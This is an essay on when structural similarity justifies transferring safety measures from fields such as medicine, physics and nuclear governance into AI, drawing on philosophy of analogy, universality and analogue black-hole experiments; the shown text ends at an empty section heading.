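# When structural similarity justifies carrying safety measures from other fields into AI

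## What it takes to carry a safety measure from one field to another

Many of the measures AI safety researchers propose to keep AI systems from causing harm come from older fields: feedback controllers from engineering, redundant components from hardware design, warning signs of collapse from ecology, and inoculation from medicine. The usual argument is that the two kinds of system share a structure, so what protects one should protect the other. The field or system a measure comes from is the source, and the one that receives it is the target. To transfer a measure is to use it in the target because it worked in the source and the two seem alike.

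In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann guessed from two similarities to morphine that a synthetic compound, meperidine, might relieve pain. He was testing it as a remedy for spasms, along with a group of other compounds that shared its similarity to morphine in chemical structure. Meperidine also made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that until then only morphine had produced. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually humans showed that it did relieve pain. The philosopher Paul Bartha recounts the case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013).

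Meperidine looked like morphine in its molecular structure and behaved like it in one respect, the curled tail. A doctor needs to know whether giving it to a patient in pain has the same effect as giving morphine, and neither similarity is enough to establish that. The same distinctions apply to any two systems. They look alike if one diagram describes the parts of both. They behave alike if they show the same patterns when left to run. They respond alike if the same intervention changes both in the same way. A safety measure is an intervention, so transferring one is justified only if the two systems respond alike. Similar parts or behaviour may be evidence of that, sometimes good evidence, but somebody has to show the connection.

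The history of heat shows how a structural similarity can mislead. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, physicists found that heat flows from hotter regions to colder ones much as a fluid would, and that the laws of the two flows have the same mathematical form. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science John Norton describes how this resemblance led to the conclusion that heat, like a fluid, is a substance whose total amount never changes. But by the middle of the nineteenth century, Joule and others had shown that heat and mechanical work convert into each other. Someone who only watched the two flows would have missed this difference, but could have found it by rubbing two surfaces together, which turns motion into heat but doesn't produce water.

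In a few areas, theory can justify applying a finding from one system to another. Physicists can show that some large-scale behaviour does not depend on microscopic details (universality), and statisticians have worked out when a causal effect measured in one population holds in another (transportability). Most proposals to carry a safety measure into AI have neither kind of support, at least at first, and rely on analogy.

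### The form of an analogical argument

In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments by analogy in a table with two columns. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid had argued that it was "not unreasonable" to suppose that living creatures inhabit the other planets, since, like Earth, they orbit the sun, take their light from it and turn on their axes, and several have moons. The table below, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses Hesse's layout to show Reid's argument for Mars.

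| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| | has a moon | has moons |
| | revolves on its axis | revolves on its axis |
| | is subject to gravity | is subject to gravity |
| Inferred similarity | supports life | may support life |

Horizontal relations run across a row and match a feature of the Earth to its counterpart on Mars, while vertical relations run down a column and connect the features of a single planet, usually as cause and effect. In terms the economist John Maynard Keynes had introduced earlier, the known similarities are the positive analogy and the known differences, such as the greater cold of Mars, are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is whatever is true of the source but still unsettled for the target, including the conclusion itself.

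Every row of Reid's table is correct, but the argument is weak because nothing connects the properties in the left-hand column, such as having a moon or turning on an axis, with the presence of life. Philosophers have disagreed about how weak it is. Susan Stebbing found it suggestive because Reid claimed so little, while John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew almost nothing about the other properties of the planets that might matter.

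Mill also held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion somewhat more probable. The exclusion of resemblances known to be irrelevant is the most important part of this claim, as an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, and "is congruent with", applied to line segments, obey the same logical rules: each thing has the relation to itself, the relation holds in both directions, and if it holds between A and B and between B and C, it holds between A and C. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but it would be absurd to treat this as even slight evidence that congruent line segments do.

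Hesse's remedy was to require that the vertical relations be causal and that the known differences include no property essential to the causal explanation. By that standard, the fluid theory of heat lost its support once physicists learned that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the way fluids flow. Her causal requirement is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, among them its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal rods attracted the laboratory fluid, so he predicted that they would also attract lightning. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction to points, only that they occurred together. The lightning rod is a safety measure that began as an analogy, but Franklin also called for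 an experiment to test his prediction.

### Why shared relations do not make a conclusion true

Structural similarity is trusted more than surface similarity, largely because of the work of the psychologist Dedre Gentner. Her 1983 theory of structure mapping describes an analogy as a match between systems of relations, regardless of what those relations connect. Voltage and water pressure look nothing alike, but they correspond because each drives a flow. The voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a resistance, and the pressure difference along a pipe equals the flow rate times a constant. Once someone has matched the relations, anything connected to them in the familiar system but missing from the new one becomes a candidate inference about the new system. People prefer to map relations that are linked by a higher-order relation such as "causes", a preference Gentner called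 systematicity.

This has strong support as a description of how people reason, and it also explains why good structural analogies are scarce. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reports an experiment in which participants had to build a persuasive argument about a scenario that matched the plot of a popular film they had seen. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% recalled the film and used it, but when only the relations matched, 30% did. A researcher who notices that two distant fields share a structure has therefore found something most people miss, and people tend to be impressed by such discoveries.

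An inference can be hard to notice and still be unsound. Achinstein's swan example already has the required structure, and a second case, which Bartha takes from McKay, shows that more shared structure can point to the wrong conclusion. The argument is that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Mars is frozen today, so it matches Antarctica in more respects than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. A score for shared structure would therefore favour life on Mars now over life on Mars then. But cold hinders life. The Antarctic microbes survive in spite of it, and early Mars was probably the better place for them. Similarly, a feature that a source and an AI system share may be one that the safety measure had to overcome in the source, in which case sharing it is no reason to expect the measure to work for AI. Gentner also treats analogy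 as inductive, so its conclusions may be false and the reasoner has to check them against what is known about the target.

### Two conditions and an objection

Bartha's own theory, the articulation model, considers the vertical relations before the similarities. Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, states it as two conditions. The first, prior association, requires the source to contain a clearly stated causal, logical or explanatory connection between the shared features and the feature the argument projects. For a safety measure, this means knowing why it worked in its original field. The second, potential for generalization, requires that there be no compelling reason to deny that the same connection could hold in the target.

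A mathematical example shows the procedure. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. This suggests the conjecture that, of all boxes whose edges have a given total length, the cube has the largest volume. The prior association is the proof for rectangles. If the sides are *x* and *y*, a fixed perimeter means that *x* + *y* = *c* for some constant *c*. The area is then *x*(*c* − *x*), and setting its derivative, *c* − 2*x*, to zero gives *x* = *c*/2, which makes the rectangle a square. The proof uses a formula for area, a formula for perimeter, the assumption that the perimeter is fixed, and a theorem about maximising a function of one variable. The conjecture is reasonable because boxes have a counterpart for each of these, including a theorem for functions of two variables. This judgement doesn't require counting the ways in which boxes resemble rectangles.

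In general, one lists the critical factors that the connection in the source field depends on and looks for their counterparts in the target field. The argument passes if at least one counterpart is known to be present and none is known to be absent. Its conclusion is then plausible only in the sense that it is a serious possibility worth investigating. The test is deliberately lenient. A factor that nobody has examined in the target field does not count against the argument, so a proposal can pass partly because that field is poorly understood. The test is a sensible way to choose experiments, but it would be a dangerous way to choose which safeguards to depend on, especially for AI systems, whose inner workings their own developers only partly understand.

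Norton doubts that any such scheme can sort good analogies from bad. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he argues that a simple rule always admits bad inferences, and that philosophers keep adding conditions to exclude them without ever finishing. Hesse's appeal to causes, for instance, requires a general account of causation, which philosophers do not have. At some point a person still has to judge the case by intuition. Norton proposes giving up the search for a rule. In his view, a particular analogical inference is good because of a particular fact that is true of both systems, a warranting fact, and finding out whether it is true is ordinary empirical work.

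Norton's first example is Galileo's discovery in 1610 of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw bright points appear in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, then grow and join it. Sunrise on Earth lights mountain peaks first in the same way. In both places, straight rays of sunlight fall on an uneven opaque surface and cast shadows, and this fact, rather than similarity alone, warrants the argument. It also allows the height of the peaks to be calculated from the geometry of triangles, and Galileo put it at up to four miles. The Earth hardly matters to the argument, and Norton remarks that a head turning in a room lit by a lantern would have served as well.

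Engineers treat the Reynolds analogy the same way. A fluid moving through a tube loses momentum to the wall through friction, and it may also lose heat to the wall. The analogy holds that one mechanism carries both, which leads to the equation *f*/8 = *St*, where the friction factor *f* measures the loss of momentum and the Stanton number *St* measures the rate of heat transfer. The equation is useful because it lets engineers estimate heat transfer from pressure drops, which are easier to measure. Engineers tested how far they could trust it by taking measurements rather than by weighing similarities against differences. They found that it is a rather poor approximation for gases in turbulent flow and that it fails for liquids and for smooth, laminar flow.

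The same analogy can also be good for one inference and bad for another. Physicists in the 1930s modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid held together by surface tension. The model places the excited energy levels of nuclei too far apart, but it does well on fission. It predicts that a nucleus with *Z* protons and *A* particles in all should become unstable once *Z*²/*A* reaches about 42, and uranium-238 lies close to that limit, at about 35.5. So it makes little sense to ask whether the nucleus is "really" like a drop, or to try to settle whether a given safety measure will work by asking whether an AI model is like an ecosystem or a patient.

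Bartha agrees that there is no universal rule, but he objects that Norton puts the warranting fact at the start of the reasoning, when researchers often reach it last, if at all. The mathematician who reasons from rectangles to boxes does not yet have the general theorem that covers both. Nineteenth-century physicists also lacked a warranting fact when they thought that the sharp lines in the spectrum of hydrogen might arise in the same way as the notes of a tuning fork or a violin string. They searched for whole-number ratios between the frequencies, and many of their contemporaries found the idea plausible. Bartha thinks they had a good analogical argument until the evidence went against it, whereas on Norton's account they never had one.

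Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, accepts that description of his view and doesn't see it as a problem. The spectral lines have a quantum-mechanical origin, so the supposed common fact was false and the inference was a fallacy, however sensible it looked at the time. His theory concerns what justifies an inference, and he finds Bartha's account useful for the separate question of how scientists find promising ones. This removes most of the disagreement. Bartha's conditions require only present knowledge, so they can be used to decide which borrowed measure deserves a trial. Deciding whether to rely on the measure requires Norton's warranting fact, which has to be true of the target. Norton gives no shortcut to finding that fact, and a scientist may be entitled to an inference, or not, without being able to tell.

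### Analogies that predict and analogies that generate

An analogy can thus support a claim about the target or suggest what to try there. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, the philosophers Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) call these uses predictive and generative. Reid's argument is predictive. Their example of a generative analogy comes from the physicist George Gamow. After reading Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA, he treated the making of proteins as a coding problem, asking how a message written in four letters (the DNA bases) translates into one written in twenty (the amino acids). The analogy gave biologists a way to work on the problem, along with the tools of cryptanalysis and information theory, but it did not give them the answer.

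Their main case is the philosopher Alex John London's 2019 proposal to judge machine learning in medicine by the standards that medicine applies to drugs. London pointed to three properties they share. Knowledge of drugs is associationist, because trials link a drug to a benefit without necessarily showing how it works. It is atheoretic, in that the evidence does not depend on a developed theory. It is also opaque, since the mechanism of many drugs remains obscure. A trained machine learning model likewise learns statistical associations from data without explicit theory, and is hard to inspect. Medicine deals with this by testing drugs in randomized controlled trials, in which chance decides who receives the treatment, and perhaps machine learning could be tested the same way.

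If the analogy is read as a prediction, it has a gap on the medical side. Experience has shown that trials manage the risks of relying on associations without a theory or a visible mechanism, but the lack of theory and mechanism does not make trials work. Ratti and Zuchowski conclude that one may hope for a similar result in machine learning but cannot deduce it. They therefore use the analogy as a source of ideas. In medicine, they argue, testing produces both a drug and information about the conditions in which it helps, including the dose and timing, the patients who benefit, and the outcomes that count. They propose a counterpart for machine learning, a "learning ensemble", which records the circumstances in which developers built and tested a system, the performance measures they chose and why, and the uses they intended. A hospital could then compare its own patients and equipment with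 those conditions before adopting the system. They illustrate the need for this record with a model that learned to recognise COVID-19 by its early symptoms, which may fail some years later, when the virus and its symptoms have changed.

The proposal is a sensible research plan. Ratti and Zuchowski count a generative analogy as successful if it leads to fruitful research, which it can do even if the measure it suggests makes nothing safer. They also point out that failed analogies are underreported, because most scientists whose borrowed strategy leads nowhere move on without writing it up. Lord Kelvin's theory of the 1860s, which treated atoms as vortices, is a rare example of a failed generative analogy that people still discuss, because its supporters were famous. The published cases therefore overstate how often borrowing works, by an amount nobody can calculate, and a list of famous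 successes is little help in judging whether the next proposal will work.

### Analogy within AI safety

Nora Ammann, a co-founder of PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, an organisation that brings scholars from other fields into AI safety), presents the study of natural intelligence as a bet that intelligent behaviour follows principles that recur, at least in part, in animals, societies and machines. If they do, researchers can learn about AI from systems that already exist. She does not need the parallels to be perfect, and she expects to learn from the places where they fail. For the conditions under which they hold, she draws on Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer. Two systems can stand in for each other when they do the same job and that job depends mainly on how their parts are organised, and little on what the parts are. Simon's example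 is electricity, which obeys Maxwell's equations whether it comes from a nuclear plant or a coal plant.

The warranting fact in this illustration is Maxwell's equations, which were established long before anyone used them to ignore the difference between power stations. The programme still hopes to find the corresponding principles for intelligent behaviour, so it is in the position Bartha describes, where the general fact is the goal of the inquiry. Ammann similarly cautions that an interesting analogy is where an investigation starts, and that experiment or formal theory eventually has to take over.

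Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, is much less hopeful. He objects that people mistake analogies for arguments, that analogies suggest a specific, credible model of AI where none exists, and that they tend to be selective. For example, one researcher compared training an AI to raising a chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and still tear off its keeper's face as an adult. Barnett asks why the comparison should not be to a golden retriever. He accepts analogies as a way to explain an idea, and as some evidence if the person using them has looked for all the relevant cases, including those that weaken the conclusion. One reader replied that forecasts about machines that do not yet exist cannot avoid analogy, and that Barnett's alternative, extrapolating from current trends, also lacks an explicit model.

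That reply is somewhat persuasive for forecasts. But Barnett mostly criticizes pictures of what future AI will be like, and a borrowed safety measure is often easier to check because researchers can try it on an existing model. His complaint about selection and his remedy apply to both, although a full search of the relevant cases is hard because people rarely report failed borrowings.

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons has drawn more of this criticism than most. Sophia Hatz, who studies peace and conflict at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. These works list large differences between the two. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and no shared shock like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. For these reasons, many of the writers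 doubt that a copy of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear materials, would work for AI. Even the more promising idea of controlling advanced chips as governments control uranium has limits, since chips give off no radiation to detect, and a trained model, once released, can spread without the chips.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, defends the comparison because much of its use does not depend on close similarity. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry between states. It also opens bold proposals to discussion, since governments in the 1940s seriously considered placing dangerous nuclear activities under an international monopoly. Differences between the fields do little harm to these generative uses. The comparison is also a source of warnings, and some of these do depend on similarity. Hatz rightly observes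 that the warning that nuclear-style inspection will fail for AI because software is hard to monitor rests on a difference between the fields. But some writers she reviews also argue that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control because it would have locked in an American advantage, and that rivals will reject AI agreements with the same defect. This prediction carries a conclusion from the nuclear case to AI, so it needs a prior association and a warranting fact as much as any proposal to copy a policy that worked.

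## Magnets, fluids and black holes: when physics shows that details do not matter

For a few kinds of behaviour, physicists can calculate which differences between two systems matter. The calculation supplies the fact that warrants the comparison, so nobody has to judge by eye whether the systems are alike enough. Behaviour is robust if it stays the same when the microscopic details of one type of system vary, for example when the molecules of a fluid attract each other a little more strongly. It is universal if it appears in different types of system, such as fluids and magnets. Physicists can establish both robustness and universality with the renormalization group, a procedure that averages out fine detail step by step and shows which details still matter at large scale.

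### Repeated averaging

The sum of many independent random quantities drawn from the same distribution usually follows a bell curve, or Gaussian, whatever the original distribution looked like. This is the central limit theorem, and it requires the distribution to have a finite variance (the usual measure of spread). *Analogies in theoretical physics* (2010) and *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory* both derive it as a case of renormalization. The procedure starts with a random quantity whose mean is zero. Each round adds two independent copies of the current quantity and divides the sum by √2. After *n* rounds, the result is the sum of 2ⁿ copies of the original quantity, divided by the square root of 2ⁿ.

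Adding two independent copies doubles the variance, and dividing the sum by √2 halves it again, so the variance stays constant. The rest of the distribution's shape can change. Its cumulants, a series of numbers that begins with the mean and the variance, describe that shape. With the variance fixed at 1, the third cumulant is the skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth is the excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy its tails are compared with a Gaussian's. Cumulants of independent quantities add, and dividing a quantity by √2 divides its *k*th cumulant by (√2)ᵏ, so each round multiplies the *k*th cumulant by 2/(√2)ᵏ.

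The table applies this to the waiting time for a random event such as a radioactive decay, in units where the mean and variance are both 1. The table leaves the mean in to show what happens to it.

| Property | Factor per round | At the start | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | √2 | 1 | 32 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skewness | 1/√2 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Excess kurtosis | 1/2 | 6 | 0.006 |

Skewness and excess kurtosis are irrelevant in the technical sense that the averaging shrinks their influence towards zero. The mean is relevant because its influence grows, so the theorem has to subtract it first. The variance stays the same. A Gaussian with mean zero is a fixed point, since adding two copies of it and dividing by √2 gives the same Gaussian. The distributions that converge to it form its basin of attraction.

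Some distributions lie outside that basin. If a lamp turned in a random direction throws a spot of light on a long straight wall, the position of the spot follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. Adding two copies and dividing by √2 gives a Cauchy distribution that is √2 times wider, so the spread grows with every round. Dividing by 2 instead keeps the spread constant, so the average of a thousand such positions is as scattered as a single one. Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group*, show that changing the divisor produces a family of other fixed points, the Lévy stable laws. Someone who assumed that averaging always keeps randomness under control would be badly wrong about any system in one of their basins.

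A detail can also be irrelevant to one quantity and relevant to another. *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem* (Amir, 2019) uses nearly the same method for the largest of many random quantities, where there are three possible limiting distributions instead of one Gaussian. Waiting times can be arbitrarily long, while numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1. Their sums approach the same Gaussian, but their maxima approach different distributions because the maximum depends on the shape of the tail. A proof that details do not affect the average therefore does not cover the worst case, which safety measures often have to deal with.

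The theorem also assumes that the quantities are independent. *Law without law or "just" limit theorems?* (2018) describes how this assumption fails so badly for matter near a critical point that one has to group the variables differently and use another limit theorem.

### Critical points

If someone seals a liquid and its vapour in a container and heats them, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser, until at a critical temperature and pressure nobody can tell them apart. A magnet has a similar point, the Curie temperature, at which its magnetization disappears. Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*, reviews what experimenters find as they approach such points. The gap between the density of the liquid and the critical density follows a power law:

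density gap ∝ |*t*|ᵝ

Here *t* is the distance from the critical temperature, as a fraction of that temperature, and β is a critical exponent. Measurements on fluids put β at about 0.33. The same law, with about the same β, describes the magnetization of a uniaxial ferromagnet, which can magnetize only up or down along one axis, and the degree of order in an alloy of two elements as its atoms lose their regular arrangement. In all three systems, moving eight times closer to the critical temperature roughly halves the quantity, whether it is a density, a magnetization or a degree of order.

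As a fluid nears its critical point, its heat capacity rises with exponent α and its compressibility with exponent γ. Together with β, these exponents satisfy α + 2β + γ = 2. Equations like this connect all the exponents, so measuring two determines the rest.

The explanation begins with the correlation length, the distance over which the parts of a system vary together. Each atom in the magnet has a spin, which makes it a tiny magnet, and it acts directly only on its neighbours. Far from the critical temperature, spins line up only over short distances. As the temperature approaches the critical point, the correlation length grows without limit, although the forces stay short-ranged. In a fluid, the same growth produces droplets that contain bubbles that contain smaller droplets, at every size. The spacing of the molecules then no longer sets a characteristic size for these structures.

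In 1936 the physicist Lev Landau tried to explain critical points by replacing each quantity with its average and ignoring fluctuations. His theory gives β = 1/2 for both fluids and magnets, which is wrong in three dimensions because fluctuations dominate near the critical point. The theory does work in more than four dimensions. A theory that ignores detail may therefore predict the same behaviour for different systems and still leave out something that matters.

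The procedure that Kenneth Wilson developed in the early 1970s removes detail while tracking what its removal does. Gryb, Palacios and Thébault (2019), in *On the Universality of Hawking Radiation*, break it into three steps:

1. Average over the fluctuations with the shortest wavelengths, which leaves a coarser description of the system.
2. Shrink all lengths by a fixed factor, so that the coarser description has the same resolution as the original.
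3. Rescale the size of the remaining fluctuations, so that the formula for the system's energy recovers its original form.

In the probability example, adding two copies corresponds to the first step and dividing by √2 to the third. The new energy formula looks like the old one but has different coupling constants, the numbers that give the strength of each interaction. Physicists then repeat the three steps and track how these numbers change. The irrelevant ones shrink towards zero, while the relevant ones grow. For a magnet, the relevant ones correspond to the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of any outside magnetic field, which is why an experimenter has to adjust both to reach the critical point.

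At the critical point, the numbers flow to a fixed point. All systems in that fixed point's basin of attraction have the same critical exponents and form a universality class. If forces act only over short distances, the class depends largely on the number of dimensions of space and the number of components in the order parameter, the quantity that is zero on one side of the transition and nonzero on the other. The order parameter has one component in a fluid, where it is a density gap, and in a uniaxial magnet, where it is a magnetization that can only point up or down. A magnet that can point in any direction has a three-component order parameter and different exponents. A uniaxial magnet therefore shares its exponents with a fluid but not with some other magnets, which counting their resemblances would not suggest.

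The Ising model shows how little the other details matter. It is a grid of arrows that each point up or down and interact with one another. Physicists invented it in the 1920s to explain magnetism, but it failed because the real explanation lies in quantum mechanics. It still gives accurate exponents for fluids and uniaxial magnets, because it belongs to the same universality class as they do.

### What universality leaves out

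Xenon and neon have the same critical exponents, but xenon's critical temperature is 17 °C and neon's is −229 °C. The critical temperature is not universal because it depends on all the couplings, including the irrelevant ones, which are irrelevant only to the behaviour close to the critical point. The constant of proportionality in the power law also varies between substances. A physicist who has studied xenon can therefore predict the shape of neon's density curve near its critical point, but has to measure where that point is.

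This is a serious limit on transferring safety measures on such grounds, because many measures depend on a threshold, such as the dose of a treatment, the number of backup components, or the reading at which an operator should shut a machine down. If an AI system shared a universality class with a well-understood physical system, its developers would know how certain quantities change near the threshold, but they would still have to find the threshold in the AI system itself, preferably without crossing it.

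Universality is also exact only in an infinite system. In *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014), Butterfield points out that the infinite limit is an idealization, since a boiling kettle contains a finite number of atoms, but that a weaker version of the same behaviour already appears in finite systems. The difference is negligible for a kettle but may matter in smaller systems. To find out, one can calculate how fast each irrelevant detail shrinks and how many rounds of averaging the system allows, as with the waiting times above, which were still slightly skewed after 1,024 copies were summed. Researchers in neural network field theory now apply such calculations to neural networks.

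### Six qualities of a universality argument

Gryb and colleagues use Wilson's argument as a standard for others. They identify six qualities that make it good:

- Degree of robustness: how much the microscopic details of one type of system can vary without changing the result.
- Degree of universality: how many different types of system the result covers.
- Physical plausibility: whether the argument applies to real systems as well as idealized ones.
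- Comprehensiveness: how many of the measurable quantities it covers.
- Empirical support: whether experiments bear it out in the systems it covers.
- Integration: whether the reasons for robustness and the reasons for universality are consistent with each other.

Gryb and colleagues consider integration crucial because the others depend on it. Wilson's argument uses a single mathematical fact, the basin of attraction, to show that neither changing the forces inside a magnet nor replacing the magnet with a fluid changes the exponents. The same fact justifies the step from the Ising model to a real magnet, since both lie in the same basin. Once physicists have shown that the result is robust, they need little further argument to extend it to other systems.

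Two sound arguments can fail to support any conclusion about the target if they aren't integrated. For example, one might show that details don't matter in an idealized version of the source, while the other shows that the source and target have the same large-scale structure, but only under conditions where the first argument breaks down.

Integration is possible without Wilson's mathematics. Many very different species have about as many males as females, and the biologist Ronald Fisher explained why. If one sex becomes rare, its members have more offspring on average, so parents who produce more of that sex have more grandchildren, and the ratio returns to 1:1. This reasoning holds whatever the population size and despite most differences between species. A safety measure would need a similar explanation, one that shows why it tolerates variation in its original field and, for the same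 reason, should work in the new one.

### Black holes

In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off thermal radiation, with a temperature proportional to the strength of gravity at the horizon, the surface from which light cannot escape. Nobody has observed this radiation. For the black holes astronomers can detect, it would be millions of times colder than the microwave glow that fills the universe.

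The calculation also has a gap. Radiation stretches enormously as it climbs away from a horizon, so radiation that arrives far away at an ordinary wavelength must have started with one shorter than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Physicists expect their current theories to fail at such short distances, and they have no accepted replacement. The physicist William Unruh worked out that, to explain the radiation a black hole of the sun's mass emits one second after it forms, the calculation uses frequencies whose energy is e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ times that of the whole universe. Hawking's prediction therefore needs an argument that physics at ultra-short distances does not affect the result.

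Physicists have offered three main kinds of argument that Hawking radiation does not depend on the details of short-distance physics. The first starts from Einstein's equivalence principle, by which gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable in a small enough region. An accelerating detector in empty space should register thermal radiation, and this effect survives some changes to short-distance physics, so perhaps Hawking radiation does too. But the argument covers only detectors close to the horizon, and nearly all the radiation that reaches distant observers comes from the extreme wavelengths it leaves out. The second derives the radiation from symmetries of the horizon, which many short-distance changes would leave intact, but it treats the horizon as fixed and ignores how a real black hole forms and evaporates. The third repeats Hawking's calculation with a different relation between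 wavelength and frequency at very short wavelengths. This works for realistic black holes and many other systems, but it covers only a narrow range of the changes that a theory of quantum gravity might bring.

The table compares them with Wilson's argument, following the assessment by Gryb and colleagues.

| Quality | Wilson's argument | Equivalence principle | Horizon symmetries | Altered wavelengths |
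|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | high | low | moderate | low for black holes |
| Universality | high | fair | low | high |
| Physical plausibility | high | low | low | high |
| Comprehensiveness | high | low | high | low |
| Empirical support | strong | none | none | some |
| Integration | yes | no | no | no |

The second and third approaches have opposite strengths, and Gryb and colleagues attribute this to the missing integration. They suggest combining the two, but the assumptions conflict because one approach needs a horizon that stays fixed and the other needs a horizon that forms.

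### Black holes in the laboratory

In 1981 Unruh proposed a way to study the problem on Earth. If water draining from a tub speeds up until it flows faster than sound travels through it, sound from beyond that point, the horizon, can't get back out. Physicists call this a dumb hole, in the sense of mute. Under suitable conditions, the equation for sound in the moving fluid has the same form as the equation for light near a black hole. A dumb hole should therefore emit a thermal stream of phonons, the quantum particles of sound, at a temperature set by how steeply the flow speed changes at the horizon.

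The fluid has its own version of the short-distance problem. The equations treat it as continuous, which stops being true at the spacing of its molecules, and the phonons trace back to wavelengths shorter than that. But physicists know what happens in a fluid at these distances. If the phonons still appear, the effect can occur even though the equations that predict it fail at short distances, at least in a fluid.

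The most detailed tests have used Bose-Einstein condensates, gases so cold that their atoms behave as a single quantum fluid. Steinhauer reported phonons that arose spontaneously in *Observation of quantum Hawking radiation and its entanglement* (2015). Ulf Leonhardt examined the published evidence and methods in *Questioning the recent observation of quantum Hawking radiation* (2016) and concluded that they left severe doubts about the claim.

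Steinhauer's group then improved the apparatus. In *Observation of thermal Hawking radiation at the Hawking temperature* (Muñoz de Nova, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018), the group held 8,000 rubidium atoms in a laser beam and used a second laser to create a step, over which the condensate poured like a waterfall. Before the step, the gas flowed at 0.23 millimetres per second, below its speed of sound of 0.52 millimetres per second. Beyond it, the flow rose to 0.90 and the speed of sound fell to 0.31, so no phonon could travel back. In Hawking's theory, each particle that escapes has a partner that falls in. The group therefore looked for density fluctuations that varied together on the two sides of the horizon, using 7,400 runs of the experiment. From the measured flow, they predicted a temperature of 0.35 billionths of a degree above absolute zero. The pattern of correlations matched a thermal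 spectrum at that temperature, with no adjustable parameters.

This impressive match has not ended the argument. In *Departing from thermality of analogue Hawking radiation in a Bose-Einstein condensate*, Isoard and Pavloff (2019) modelled such a condensate and found that its radiation should depart significantly from a thermal spectrum. They also pointed to a negative analogy, because the laws of black hole thermodynamics require Hawking's radiation to be thermal and no such general law applies to a condensate. According to *Gravitational Waves and Black Hole perturbations in Acoustic Analogues* (2024), physicists still disagree about whether anyone has detected spontaneous emission in these experiments, although the correlations point to the paired process that Hawking's theory predicts.

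### How much a source can tell us about its target

If the experiments were beyond dispute, they would be internally valid, a term that *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016) uses for experiments that teach us about the system on the laboratory bench. An experiment is externally valid if it also teaches us about the systems we care about, which requires a connection between those systems and the one on the bench.

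A simple calculation shows how much depends on the connection. Let *s* be the probability that one mechanism governs both source and target. If it does, they always agree: either the effect occurs in both or it occurs in neither. If it does not, they are independent. In either case, each has a 50% chance of showing the effect. Once someone observes the effect in the source, the probability that it also occurs in the target is

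*s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × 0.5

The success raises the probability for the target from 0.5 to only 0.55 if *s* is 0.1, but to 0.90 if *s* is 0.8, even though the experiment is equally good in both cases. The effect had a 50% chance of appearing in the source whether or not the mechanism is shared. The success therefore does not make a shared mechanism any more likely, and evidence for one has to come from elsewhere.

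Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2019), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, give a fuller version of this reasoning. They use Bayesian probability, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief that change with evidence. Let M be the claim that Hawking's model is accurate for black holes, and E the observation of the effect in the laboratory. If nothing connects the two systems, E leaves the probability of M exactly where it was, even though the two sets of equations have the same form. So they add a shared assumption, X: that physics at very high frequencies does not significantly affect the radiation. X makes both the laboratory effect and the accuracy of the black hole model more likely. Writing *x* for the probability of X, they find that E raises the probability of M by

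[*x*(1 − *x*) / P(E)] × [P(E given X) − P(E given not X)] × [P(M given X) − P(M given not X)]

The increase is positive if *x* is neither 0 nor 1 and both differences are positive. Here, unlike in the simple case above, the success also supports the shared assumption, because the effect is more likely to appear if X is true.

Each successful repeat of the test in another medium, such as liquid helium or optical fibres, raises the probability of M, but the total increase can never exceed (1 − *x*) × [P(M given X) − P(M given not X)]. For someone who already thinks X more likely than not, three or four successes produce most of the possible increase. Under the paper's assumptions, a success in a source whose physics is already well understood also supports M less than one in a poorly understood source, because an expected success gives little reason to change one's mind about X.

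Bouncing oil droplets strikingly resemble quantum particles, but no assumption like X supports the comparison. In 2005 a Paris team led by Yves Couder and Emmanuel Fort found that a droplet on a vibrating fluid can "walk" across the surface, steered by the waves it makes. Later experiments reported behaviour that had seemed peculiar to quantum particles, such as fixed orbits, though other groups had trouble reproducing some of the results. *What can bouncing oil droplets tell us about quantum mechanics?* (Evans and Thébault, 2020) concludes that the droplets help people understand one interpretation of quantum mechanics by illustrating how a wave might guide a particle, but do not confirm that interpretation.

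### The charge of circularity

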